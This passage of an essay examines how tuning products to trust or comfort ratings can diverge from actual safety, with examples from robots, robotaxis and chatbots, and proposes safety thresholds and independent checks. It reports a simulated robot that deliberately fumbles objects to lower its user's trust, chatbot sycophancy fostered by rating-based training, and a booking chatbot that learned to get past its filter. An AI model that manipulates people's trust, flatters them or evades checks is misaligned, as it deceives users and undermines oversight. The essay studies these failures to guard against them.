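Trust can be a poor target for robots too. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which a person and a robot arm clear bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table. The person can let the robot take each object or move it themselves. The team gains 3 points if the robot moves the glass safely, loses 9 if it breaks the glass, and gets 0 if the person moves it. The researchers used data from 222 people to model how trust, measured from 1 to 7, changes with the robot's successes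 and failures. In a questionnaire, they asked people how predictable and dependable the robot was, not how safe they felt.

They then simulated a robot that fails with the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try scores an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the person should step in. Over 10,000 simulated runs, a robot programmed to maximise trust averaged −1.65 points, and one programmed to maximise the team's score averaged −1.36. The score-maximising robot started with the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it deliberately fumbled the bottles so that the person would be wary enough to take over the glass.

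The difference of 0.29 points is small, and no real person worked with either robot. Failing deliberately would also be a bad idea with anything heavier than a plastic bottle. A robot that can talk could instead warn people that it often drops glasses. Still, the simulation is a clear example of a system that performs better when people trust it less.

Suppose a company tunes its automated cars' braking to passengers' comfort ratings, and routine braking softens from 3 to 2 metres per second squared. From 30 miles per hour, a car needs 45 metres to stop instead of 30. If the car starts braking earlier to compensate, drivers behind get more warning and may hit it less often. Otherwise, it has less room to stop when someone steps into the road. An evaluator would have to measure both effects. The company should leave emergency braking out of the tuning.

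### The case for raising felt safety

People can't benefit from a safe product that they refuse to use. If a share s of all miles moves from an old product to a new one, the overall incident rate is:

overall rate = s × new rate + (1 − s) × old rate

A cue that makes a product slightly more dangerous can still prevent crashes if it draws people away from a more dangerous alternative. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, robotaxis have 1.3, and frightened passengers use robotaxis for only 10% of their miles. The overall rate is 3.73. If the company adds a calm voice that raises the share to 50% but makes passengers a little careless, so that the robotaxis' rate rises to 1.5, the overall rate falls to 2.75.

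By the same arithmetic, reassurance does harm when it moves people to a less safe product. If robotaxis had 6 crashes per million miles, raising their share from 10% to 50% would increase the overall rate from 4.2 to 5.0, even if the voice made nobody careless. A company therefore has to know how safe its product is compared with what people would otherwise use before it can justify reassuring them.

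Low trust can also stop people from using a capable machine well. In experiments by Chen and colleagues with a real robot that never failed, some participants stopped it from moving a wine glass because they feared the glass would break. When the robot moved bottles first to build trust, online participants stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for a can. The added trust was deserved because the robot could do the job.

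Fear may itself create hazards near a moving robot. Someone who suddenly jumps aside is harder for the robot to avoid than someone who keeps walking, and may step into the path of a forklift. This is plausible, but an evaluator should check it by recording how people move. The evaluator should not assume that calmer people are always safer, because they may also walk closer to the robot.

A company that makes its chatbot safer but less flattering may lose users to a rival that still flatters them, and the safer chatbot then does those users no good. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because its successor seemed cold. Only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, so the protesters may not have been typical.

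### Remedies and their limits

The most important remedy is a minimum level of actual safety that no rating can offset. Many companies combine scores in a weighted sum, so a large gain in approval can outweigh a loss of safety. With a threshold, the company first discards every version that isn't safe enough, then picks the highest-rated of the rest. In the delivery-robot example with r = −0.3, suppose the company accepts only robots of at least average safety, which leaves about 50. The top-rated of these is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on felt safety and 0.6 above it on actual safety. Its gain in felt safety is about a quarter smaller than if the company had chosen by rating alone, but that choice would have put actual safety 0.75 below the mean.

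Han and colleagues suggest a rule like this for their chatbot. Hearts would count only for answers that already score high on helpfulness. They had not yet tested the rule.

The calculation assumes that the company can measure actual safety exactly, which it can't do when harm is rare. "No significant difference" is a poor test because almost any product would pass it in a small study. The company should instead require evidence that any loss of safety is smaller than a limit set in advance. Google's chatbot for preparing patients for appointments would pass the first test but fail a rule that allowed a loss of at most 5 percentage points, because the interval included a loss of about 8 points.

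When a company tests many versions of a product, unsafe ones can also pass by chance. If 100 versions are all slightly too dangerous and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass, and the company will release the most popular of these. It should therefore test the chosen version again on new data before releasing it.

Another remedy is to keep some outcome measures out of the tuning as an independent check, such as an incident rate, a blinded clinician's review or an attempt to break into the finished code. A measure is no longer independent once developers train against it, as happened when the booking chatbot learned to get past its filter. It also loses some of its value each time developers adjust the product to improve the results, so evaluators need a supply of fresh test cases.

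An independent check can still miss harm if it tests the wrong cases. The benchmarks in the study by Williams and colleagues played no part in the tuning, but they didn't include the kind of user the chatbot had learned to exploit. Evaluators should draw cases from the conversations or trips on which the company tuned the product, and deliberately include small groups such as people in crisis.

Developers can also penalise the unwanted behaviour directly. Shapira and colleagues mathematically derived the smallest deduction from the scores of agreeing answers that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, but they did not test how this penalty affects a chatbot's other abilities. Applying it requires software that recognises such agreement. The software may miss cases where a chatbot endorses a belief by leaving out the other side, and further training could then favour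 the kinds of flattery that the software misses.

Changing who gives the ratings may be simpler. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy grows most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. Thumbs ratings always come from that person. Independent raters would reduce the problem, but the researchers haven't tested this, and independent raters can also prefer supportive answers.

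Delayed ratings give people time to find out whether advice was good. These ratings work best for harms that users eventually notice, such as the effects of a message they regret sending. Waiting a month won't lower the rating of someone who still holds a false belief, and people who have stopped using the product may not answer.

Tuning a product to return visits instead of perception scores may still reward some of the same charm. At Meta, new users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week. Return visits can show that users value a product but not that it is safe, though they are tempting to use because companies record them automatically.

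Companies can also tie safety cues to the real state of the system. Suppose a delivery robot detects 95% of pedestrians and has near passes with 1% of those it detects and 20% of those it misses. If its green light is always on, a pedestrian can't use it to tell whether the robot has detected her. If the light comes on only when the robot has detected her, she can step back when it stays dark. Designers who tune for felt safety then have a reason to improve detection, because better detection turns the light on more often.

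Such a cue is reliable only if the system that triggers it is reliable. A robot that mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian may show the green light to someone it hasn't seen. People may also walk closer when the light is on, which offsets some of the protection. An evaluator should compare near-pass rates with the light on and off, then check whether adding the light lowers the total number of near passes.

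### What to decide before release

A release decision needs a definition of "safe" that doesn't depend on ratings. A product could reasonably be called safe if it stays within its limit for every serious hazard and every affected group, and is at least as safe as what people would otherwise use. If there isn't enough evidence to tell, the company should treat the product as not yet safe and collect more data in simulations or a small supervised trial.

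| | It is safe | It is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| **It feels safe** | Release it and keep counting incidents | Don't release it, however high the ratings |
| **It feels unsafe** | Look for an overlooked hazard, then release it and make its protections visible | Don't release it, and remove the hazard before adding reassurance |

A product that feels safe and is safe needs no more reassurance. The company should keep counting incidents after release, because users may pay less attention as they get used to the product. It should also repeat the safety tests after each update, including updates meant to change only the tone.

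When a product feels safe but isn't, high ratings are a reason for more caution, because people will use it more and watch it less closely. If the product is already on the market, the company should restore an earlier version that passes the tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or restrict the dangerous use until it removes the hazard. A warning can help in the meantime, but only if observation shows that people act on it.

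If a product is safe but feels unsafe, the company should talk with the people who are afraid, because they may have noticed a hazard that the tests left out. If further tests find nothing, the company can show people the real protections, let them try the product at a slow speed, and leave them free to decline. Tuning for felt safety is most useful in this case, as long as the company measures actual safety again afterwards.

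If a product feels unsafe and is unsafe, people's fear protects them. A robotics team under pressure to improve its ratings may be tempted to add a friendlier voice first, because that takes a week and new brakes take a year. During that year, people would walk closer to a robot that still can't stop in time, so the team has to install the brakes before it changes the voice.
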